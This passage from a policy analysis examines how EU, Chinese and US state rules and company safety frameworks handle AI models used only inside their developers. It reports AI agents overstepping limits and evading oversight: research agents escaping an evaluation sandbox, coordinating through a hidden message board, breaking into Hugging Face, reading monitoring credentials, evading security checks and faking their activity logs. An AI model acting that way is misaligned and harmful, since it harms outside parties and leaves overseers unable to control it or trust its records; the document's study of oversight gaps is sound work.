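Some duties apply before a model is placed on the market. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once a model meets the 10^25 threshold or it becomes known that the model will meet it. Because developers plan large training runs and reserve the chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks begin then, possibly before the model exists.

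The notification gives the estimated number of operations to two significant figures and explains how the developer worked it out. The estimate may be off by up to 30%. It includes the computing used to generate private synthetic training data, even data the developer later discarded, but not the computing used for safety tests. A developer can argue that its model does not in fact pose systemic risk, but it may not rely on its safeguards to show this. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

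The guidelines also define a model's lifecycle, which begins at the start of the large pre-training run and includes everything the developer does to the model afterwards. Snapshots and fine-tuned versions are therefore not new models, and the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the lifecycle, including before placing the model on the market.

This could change how one counts Anthropic's models. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share weights, would be a single model in the EU. If Anthropic had built them by further training on the same pre-training run as Mythos Preview, all three would be one model regardless of their names, and Anthropic would have placed it on the market when it first supplied any of them to an EU customer.

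Taken literally, the definition in Article 3(63) conflicts with these early duties, because a model still in development would not yet be a general-purpose model and there would be nothing to notify before training. The Commission avoids this conflict by looking at what the developer intends. In its guidelines, it expects notification from providers who are training, or planning to train, a model "with a view to placing the model on the market". The FAQ likewise refers to models "to be placed on the EU market".

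On this reading, the early duties do not apply to a model that its developer never intends to place on the EU market. A US company could train a model far above the threshold, use it only in California, and not have to notify the Commission. A stricter reading is possible because Article 52 does not mention intention, but "provider" means a company that places a model on the market, which this company would not do. The company would have to notify the Commission if it planned to use the model in the EU for work that the Commission treats as market placement.

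A developer that changes its mind would presumably have to notify promptly once it decided to enter the EU market. Outsiders could not easily tell when it made that decision, so the duty is also hard to apply to a finished model that the company keeps in reserve.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies some commitments throughout a model's lifecycle and links others to the model's placement on the market.

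Signatories agree to assess systemic risks during development and again after certain changes, such as giving a model new tools or more computing power when it runs. They may continue developing or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable, by criteria they largely set themselves. They also agree to report serious incidents at any stage of a model's life. For a model already within the Act's scope, these commitments apply even while only staff have access.

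Signatories don't have to give regulators the detailed Model Report until they place a model on the market. The report contains the evaluation results and describes the model's abilities, its versions, and how people have used it so far, including any use in developing or testing other models. The company must update the report if a change in the model undermines the original case for its safety, but the company decides whether that has happened.

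As Kwon and Casper point out, this leaves regulators with very little information about a model that stays inside the company. They receive reports of serious incidents and the developer's general safety framework, which describes its procedures, but not the test results for that particular model. This is strange, because the company may have run all the tests the Code requires and have the results on file.

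The due date of the Model Report therefore depends on the dispute about staff use. If giving a coding agent to engineers in Dublin places the underlying model on the market, the report is due by that day; otherwise, the provider can wait until it has its first EU customer. The public may see little of the report in either case, because the Act itself requires providers to publish only a summary of a model's training content. That summary is closer to what California's AB 2013 requires than to the transparency report under SB 53.

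### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models, order safety measures, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began.

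The Act's first serious test involved an unreleased model. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post.

Lawyers have since disagreed about whether the Act applied. The legal commentator Zhang Ying, in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), argues that the Act has a structural gap because its duties assume a model has been placed on the market, and OpenAI was only testing these models. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI did have to report this incident but that similar ones in future might not have to be reported. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to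 assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act.

The Commission has acted as though it has authority over such incidents, without publicly settling the legal point. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Market placement depends on which versions of the models were available in the EU, but the Commission would not comment on this, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

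*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported, citing Euronews, that by mid-October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies. In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes the Commission as still gathering information. The newsletter also covers an open letter from several civil society groups, who want the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

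An investigation could end without answering the question about staff use. Both companies have other models on the EU market, and the Commission might find a breach in how they handled security or reported the incidents. Unless a company argued that the Act doesn't cover unreleased models, a court wouldn't have to decide whether it does.

### China's public-service test

China's main rules in this area are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer services to the public in China. Article 2 exempts companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

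A Chinese developer whose staff use an unreleased model every day has no obligations under the Interim Measures for that use, whereas European lawyers disagree about how EU rules treat the same case. The model's capability makes no difference, because the Measures have no computing threshold. The Measures regulate training, for example by requiring lawful sources of data, but only for companies that provide a covered service. A service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator.

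It is less clear whether the measures cover access for selected partners. They count a company as a provider even if it offers its service through a programming interface, which suggests that they can apply to services for businesses. But they do not define "the public", so a programme for a few dozen chosen companies may not count as a service to the public. In California, the same programme would clearly be deployment unless it was mainly for evaluation.

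Later rules, up to January 2026, did not remove the exemption. The measures on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, apply to online services that earlier rules already covered. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article on AI that commits the state to supporting research and strengthening risk monitoring, but the article creates no specific duty for a developer that uses its own model.

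China's research ethics rules apply earlier. Since December 2023, institutions have had to review the ethics of certain research before they start it, and outside experts must review some sensitive projects a second time. These include developing algorithms that could mobilise public opinion, a description that might fit a large language model. The review covers the planned research and does not require the developer to tell the public that a finished model exists.

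## How do the companies' own safety frameworks define deployment?

Most large AI developers publish a safety framework, a policy that the company writes and can change itself, on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Several of these frameworks count use by the developer's own staff as a form of deployment, but the US statutes and China's main rules do not. OpenAI draws the line based on where a model runs, and Google DeepMind based on how widely staff use it and how capable it is. Anthropic now relies mainly on regular reports about the models in use.

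### OpenAI's written policies

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. Roughly, a High model would make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model would open up new ones. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a Critical model, the framework also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

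These rules treat deployment as a step that follows development, but staff use is not clearly either one. An engineer who uses an unreleased model to write product code is not developing that model, but no customer has it yet. If "deploy" means external deployment, the rule for High models would not stop staff from using one widely. The ambiguity matters much less for Critical models, which need safeguards before any deployment, internal or external.

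OpenAI first placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level on 1 September 2026. Its *Path to Astra* explains that the model could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.

A second policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), uses "deployment" differently. It sets out how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Its risk assessments apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, "and in some cases internally", where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. Staff use therefore counts as deployment in this document, but only some of it leads to an assessment.

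### OpenAI's review before each stage

OpenAI gave its clearest definition of deployment on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. The most detailed account of the document is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

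During research, staff train, test and use the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet connection. Internal deployment begins when employees use it outside the sandbox for their ordinary work, for example through a staff version of ChatGPT. The model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk.

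Before allowing employees to use a new model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as its developers intend (its alignment) and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of staff sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to see how the new model tends to behave. OpenAI also applies the same classifiers it uses for the public, which block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Employees who use Codex must generally turn on a checker that sends risky-looking actions back to them for a decision.

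External deployment requires more tests, including automated attacks on the safeguards, and a published system card. For its most capable models, OpenAI also brings in outside testers. It reviews the warnings its monitoring produced during staff use, so internal deployment provides part of the evidence for release.

Oddly, this definition can exclude very large research operations. OpenAI points out that research can involve larger operations than public release does, citing the 10,000 agents it set to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If those agents ran inside a sandbox, the model was not internally deployed in OpenAI's sense, even though it was doing valuable work on an enormous scale. It would be hard to deny that this was "extensive" internal use, the term in SB 53.

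OpenAI has a reason to draw the line at the sandbox, since a model that cannot reach anything outside can do less damage, but sandboxes do not always contain models. The main model behind the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. On 20 September, another research model used a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it.

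The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It has since built a central control system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function.

As with Claude Mythos Preview, staff use of an OpenAI model uncovered problems that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a few employees a model trained for long-running tasks, which then failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It presents the episode as a success for "iterative deployment", which implies that staff use is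 deployment.

The strictness of the stage reviews depends on what evidence OpenAI accepts. The company says it will stop training or delay a release if the evidence falls short of its standard, and a committee of its nonprofit foundation's board oversees these decisions. It would like the evidence to take the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but says that full safety cases are still an aspiration.

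### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* once set conditions for storing a model as well as deploying it. Version 2.1, from March 2025, allowed the company to "deploy or store a model" if either the model's abilities were far enough from the danger thresholds or Anthropic had put stronger safeguards in place and run a follow-up assessment. The word "store" is unusual, and it extended the rule to weights that nobody was running, which makes sense if one worry is theft. Version 2.2, two months later, kept this wording.

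Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that text on 24 February 2026. It opens with recommendations for the whole industry and moves the AI Safety Levels, the tiers of safeguards that earlier versions were built around, to an appendix. According to Anthropic's (2026) change log, the rewrite added Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which "quantify risk across all our deployed models". In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) says it aimed to keep what had worked while making its decisions more transparent and accountable.

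Broadly, the revision replaced a fixed condition on deploying or storing a model with regular public explanations of risk. These explanations are more informative than a statement that a model has met a standard, but a company can publish them months after its staff start using the model. A fixed condition can prevent that use.

The new policy took effect on the day Anthropic's staff received the first early version of Mythos Preview. The timing may be a coincidence, but it means the older condition never applied to general staff use of that model.

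Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since:

- Version 3.1, in April, clarified the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It also stated that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy does not require it.
- Version 3.2, later that month, gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. The trust can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves the choice of reviewers.
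- Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons and refined the approach to updates about individual models between Risk Reports.
- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps the Risk Reports and has separate rules on their scope, timing, redactions and outside review.

Anthropic's next full report, the August *Risk Report* (2026), shows how the company applies the policy to staff use. It discusses unreleased models and describes a review that takes place before internal deployment. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that one of these models, known only as Model 2, was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, and that staff used it heavily to write software and automate engineering work. So Anthropic can do a full risk assessment of a model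 that has no customers.

The report also gives a good reason for covering staff use. For some kinds of misalignment, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from outside use "unlikely compared with internal usage". A model working inside its developer's systems may be able to affect the code, security and training of later models, which a customer's chatbot normally cannot do. If Anthropic is right, a framework that applied only to customers' use would miss most of this risk.

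### Anthropic's 14-day wait and release pause

Anthropic announced further limits on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), said that the company would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (research to make AI more capable). The essay also argues for legal "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. The 14-day wait is a small, voluntary version of such a limit.

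The rule depends on the purpose of the work. On its face, it would let an engineer use a new model on the first day to fix the company's website, but not to design a better training method. That distinction will be hard to apply in a company where the same tools and code serve both products and research.

Much also depends on when the 14 days begin. Staff may start by using early snapshots of a model, as they did with Mythos Preview. If the period began with the first usable snapshot, it could end before the finished model existed. If it restarted with each snapshot, researchers might wait for months. A sensible rule would probably restart the period only after a large jump in ability, though someone would have to decide what counts as large.

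Two weeks is far longer than the 24-hour review that Mythos Preview received. But waiting alone doesn't reveal much, since the most worrying behaviour in that model appeared only when employees were using it. The delay will help most if Anthropic uses it for closely monitored work of other kinds.

The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) says the pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with development. The pause does not in itself stop staff or selected partners from using a new model, and if it lasts, it may well increase the number of strong models that only insiders can use. The third measure affects training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026)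 reported that Anthropic had delayed its next model. The delay to pretraining is at least six weeks.

Amodei calls these actions first steps that Anthropic hopes to formalise. They are not yet part of the Responsible Scaling Policy. On 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The February 2025 version required a safety case before general availability, so use by staff or a small partner programme would not have triggered it. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment, but only for models that reach the levels for advanced AI research. Under that addition, a model with dangerous capabilities only in biology would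 not trigger an internal review, however many employees used it.

Meta's framework of February 2025 mostly refers to release. Meta does not release a model it judges to be high risk, and it limits access to a core research team until it has reduced the risk. At the critical level, it stops development and restricts access to a small number of experts. Unlike a review before internal deployment, these limits prevent most staff from using the model at all.

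The other three companies tie their main decisions to deployment. In their 2025 frameworks, Microsoft requires further review and safeguards before it deploys a model that it rates as high or critical risk, and Amazon promises not to deploy a model that exceeds its thresholds unless suitable safeguards are in place. xAI sets numerical limits, including a requirement that a model be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on a test of honesty under pressure, which is a low bar. Such promises limit staff use only if the company counts staff use as deployment.

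METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, compares companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It finds that they typically specify when to run evaluations, such as during training and before and after deployment, and include conditions for halting development. A company that tests during training may therefore know about a dangerous ability well before any deployment rule applies.

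| Framework | When the main checks fall due | Treatment of staff use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Before deployment at the High level; during development at the Critical level | Safeguards apply at the Critical level whatever the deployment plans |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Risk assessment of externally deployed models | Covered "in some cases", for the risk of evading oversight |
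| OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) | Before each move to a new stage | Internal deployment, once it happens outside the sandbox |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Regular Risk Reports | The August report covers an unreleased model that staff used heavily |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Before external launch, at a critical capability level | Covered if large-scale and the model has advanced AI research abilities |
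| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Before release | Only a core research team has access to a high-risk model |
| Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (2025) | Before deployment | Depends on whether the company counts it as deployment |

Suppose 500 engineers start using a new model to write product code, outside any sandbox. OpenAI would call this internal deployment and should have reviewed the model first. Google DeepMind would need a safety case only if 500 people counted as large-scale use and the model had reached one of the company's AI research levels. Meta would not give most of the engineers access if it had rated the model high risk. Anthropic would review the model before wide use and discuss it in a later Risk Report.

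None of these rules specifies how many users or how much computing makes staff use large-scale. Head count would be a poor measure, since one researcher can now direct thousands of agents. The amount of inference would be a better measure, and developers already record it to manage their chips.

### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger limits on advanced AI, asked OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developer Z.ai how they handle "broad internal deployment". One question was whether outside safety tests took place before or after that point. OpenAI answered that its outside tests were complete only afterward. One other company answered that all of its outside tests came before. Another said it had by then finished the outside tests on cyberattacks, scheming (covertly working against the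 developer) and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances).

The institute also asked how much safety testing each company requires before broad internal use. The replies ranged from no formal requirements to the same effort as for external deployment. OpenAI did not choose any of the listed options. It replied that models at the Critical level, or forecast to reach it, would need extra safeguards during development, and that it had no such models. It did not say what it required for a High model.

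A third question listed specific safeguards for staff use. One reply included keeping logs of all inputs and outputs for at least 30 days and restricting access to versions without safeguards. OpenAI referred to its previous answer, so the survey does not establish whether it kept such logs at the time.

These are the companies' own descriptions of their practices, and they have an interest in looking careful. The question about timing also covers only outside tests, so OpenAI could have answered "after" even if its own staff had tested extensively beforehand. The answers are out of date in at least one respect, since OpenAI replied before it classified Astra as Critical, and its November document now describes a review before internal deployment.

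The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment "before broad internal use rather than after". This is consistent with OpenAI's earlier answer.

### Who can change or waive a framework?

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The index advises OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the group, and to make its thresholds measurable and enforceable by outsiders. Removing that power would help, but the group would still consist of OpenAI employees.

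The Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's current policy has an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. Such clauses make each company's promise depend partly on the least careful developer, though they are understandable because a company that holds back alone may achieve little.

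OpenAI reviews its Frontier Governance Framework at least once a year, and senior executives, including those in charge of safety, information security and legal affairs, can propose changes, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees can report suspected breaches and, since early 2026, ask informally about possible ones. The company has sometimes loosened a rule after finding it hard to follow. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, arguing that a short one led to rushed work. The argument is plausible, and Anthropic deserves credit for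 disclosing such a small lapse, but the change also shows how easily a company can revise a deadline it set for itself.

### How far SB 53 makes a framework binding

California's SB 53 turns some of these promises into legal duties. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a large frontier developer fails to comply with its own published framework. The company must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It doesn't need permission to make the change, so it could weaken a rule, act under the weaker version, and tell the public a few weeks later.

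The duty applies to the framework that a company publishes to satisfy the law, which may not be its best-known one. In announcing its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, which includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". Breaching the Frontier Governance Framework would fairly clearly be a violation, but it is much less clear that the attorney general could penalise OpenAI for departing from a part of the Preparedness Framework that the Frontier Governance Framework leaves out. Anthropic similarly calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, and it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025.

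SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI's description of its framework's scope mentions internal deployment only in connection with that risk, so its wording looks narrower than the statute's. An employee who used an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack would also pose a risk from internal use, even if the model obeyed every instruction. OpenAI may well address that danger elsewhere.

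Vague standards are also hard to enforce. The attorney general could show fairly easily that a company skipped a review its framework required. Proving that the company had not "sufficiently minimized" a risk would be much harder, because the company made that judgement itself. And if a framework allows a company's leadership to reject its safety group's advice, doing so does not breach the framework.

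SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk fills part of this gap, because it also covers statements made outside the official framework. If Anthropic told the public that it was observing the 14-day wait while its researchers were already using a new model to build the next one, the statement might break the law even though the wait appears in no framework. To enforce the ban, the attorney general would first have to learn how the researchers were using the model.

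## What must be disclosed about a model used only inside the company?

Customers cannot misuse a model that stays inside its developer, but staff often run such a model with fewer safeguards and connect it to systems that no customer could reach. California requires large developers to give the state some information about this internal use, and New York will do the same from January 2027, but the public learns much less. A California official concluded that the state's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

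### Why internal use has its own risks

A customer's chatbot refuses many requests and usually works only with what the customer gives it. Kwon and Casper point out that employees may have a "helpful-only" version that attempts whatever they ask. An internal research agent may also be able to change experimental code or start training runs. Delaney and colleagues warn that if the model also helps build its successor, damage from sabotage, by the model or by a malicious employee, could accumulate before anyone noticed.

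METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that testing a model just before release is not enough. Testing just before sale makes sense for cars and toys because they mainly endanger the buyer, but a powerful AI model can harm people who never use it. Thieves might take the weights, an employee might secretly misuse the model, or an agent might pursue a goal that nobody gave it. If staff have already used the model for months, a test shortly before release comes too late to prevent any of this. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to publish their policies for non-public models. It did not ask them to publish everything, since secrecy about a model gives it some protection.

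An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point in November 2026, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The quote appears in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story that draws on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that many employees doubt the companies can release them safely, and that some people are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, but Anthropic announced a pause on general releases six days later, which fits their account.

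### The Hugging Face breach

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on a model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Internal Model 1 was one of several research models that OpenAI began training in May and June 2026.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well the models could hack. In the test, an agent has to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden answer. OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block such work so that it could see the models' full abilities. It kept the agents in a sandbox with no internet access except through an internal service that fetched software packages.

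Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents that got stuck exploited flaws in the package service to reach the internet, and also used the service to leave messages for one another. They then searched Hugging Face for the answers. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that they ran code on 41 production servers there and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a monitoring tool that had raised an alert about the agents.

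The public learned of this in stages.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet | Nothing |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue | Nothing |
| 10–12 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | An AI agent system was responsible, but nobody had said whose |
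| 21 July | OpenAI came forward | The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release model" |
| 28 July | OpenAI updated its statement | The second model was a research prototype, never meant for release |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff spoke at a security conference | The agents had cooperated through a secret message board |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published reports | OpenAI had received warnings in May and June |

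Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack in some detail, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that the company did not know which model was behind it. An alert on 19 July led to an investigation at OpenAI, whose security team made the connection to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI went public on 21 July, about eight weeks after another of its teams had first seen agents on the internet. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with an outage of the package service in early July did not know about the message board.

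The change in how OpenAI (2026) described the second model has some legal importance, because "pre-release" suggests a product on its way to customers, and the EU's early duties seem to depend on whether a developer intends to put a model on the market. The later description may well be right, but nobody outside the company could check it, or OpenAI's statement that it had since deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access.

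OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to investigate, and they produced a 91-page report. Fortune (2026) says that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards and response had been. In September, other researchers said that agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses as early as May, before either period began (CNA, *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, 2026).

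This may not count as internal use, because the agents were in training or under test and nobody was relying on them for the company's ordinary work. A rule limited to ordinary work would not have covered any of this episode.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose nearly the same duties concerning internal use. Kwon and Casper set them out in detail.

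| Document | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, with a section on catastrophic risk from internal use | The public | The developer reviews it every year |
| Summary of any assessment of that risk | The state, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report of a "critical safety incident", stating whether it involved internal use | The state | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York; within 24 hours in both if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

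The framework describes procedures and need not name any model, so it can be complete and accurate without revealing that staff have started using a new one.

The summaries are the only regular reports about internal use, and only large developers have to send them. In California, they must cover "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use", as quoted on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services. They are due every three months, unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing.

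The word "any" may leave a loophole, because a company that does no assessments would have nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that such duties can reward a company for skipping assessments or doing them badly. In California, a large developer could do rather little assessment but could not safely skip it altogether, because it must follow its own framework, which has to cover internal use.

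Incident reports also go to the state, and SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the public. The developer has 15 days to report from when it discovers the incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. In a large company, the deadline can therefore depend on whose knowledge counts as discovery. If the breach had been reportable and OpenAI had discovered it on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI went public. But if the sighting in late May counted as the discovery, and the escape onto the internet was part of the same incident, the deadline would have passed around 10 June, a month before the agents reached Hugging Face.

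### Why the breach apparently did not count

The California, New York and Illinois laws define a critical safety incident identically. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

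In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the breach might fail this test. It was unclear whether the agents had hidden anything from OpenAI. The evaluation was designed to measure hacking, so it probably did not excuse an unplanned attack on a real company. Catastrophic risk looked like the hardest element to prove, since the breach had injured nobody and cost little. SB 53 excludes only tests designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour itself, although KQED states without qualification that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

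On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold". That conclusion became harder to defend 16 days later, when the technical reports came out. METR and Redwood found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, and Mission Local says the agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. That is deception in the ordinary sense of the word, at least where the logs and checks were OpenAI's. Whether it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe is arguable, though OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot".

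Arnold and Llerena also object to the definition because a developer may need a long investigation to establish whether a model deceived it, and an incident report is supposed to help start such investigations. They would require developers to report the theft of a model, or the loss of control over one, even if nobody was harmed. A developer could send a short notice first and the details after dealing with the emergency. This seems right, since a short notice takes little work.

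OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, and those breakouts didn't trigger the law either. In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act cites the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. But the bill would require reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out, so it might not have covered the breach.

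### When does internal use become extensive?

Both laws tie a large developer's review of its safeguards to the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Kwon and Casper note that it could mean how long or how heavily staff use the model, how closely they connect it to other systems, or how much they rely on its output.

Suppose a developer with 3,000 employees gives a new model to ten researchers and widens access over three months.

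| Week | Users | Work | Agents running at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 researchers | Experiments on training methods | 2,000 |
| 4 | 150 engineers and researchers | Product code as well | 3,000 |
| 8 | 900 staff | The model also checks every change to the company's code | 6,000 |
| 12 | All 3,000 staff | Most office work | 9,000 |

If "extensively" meant use by half the staff, the review would be due some time after week 8. If it meant that the company relied on the model, the natural date would be week 8, when every code change passes through the model. If it meant 1,000 agents, the company would have to finish the review before the first ten researchers started, since each of them directs 200. A company could defend any of these readings. It might also expand access so gradually that it never recognised any step as a decision to use the model extensively.

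Counting the people who used Internal Model 1 would have understated the scale of its activity. According to OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, only "a small number of OpenAI personnel" used it, for internal research. But about 1,200 agents found the message board and some 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

The quarterly summaries cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, whether or not the model is used "extensively", so an assessment of the ten researchers' work would belong in one. The review of whether the safeguards are good enough does depend on that word, and it ought to happen before access widens.

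A developer can settle the matter in its own framework, for example by promising a review before more than 100 people or 1,000 agents use a model. The attorney general could then check whether it had kept the promise. If a developer only repeats the statute's wording, the attorney general has much less to check, so the law gives developers a reason to be vague. New York's new office could fix this by making a rule.

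### What regulators cannot see

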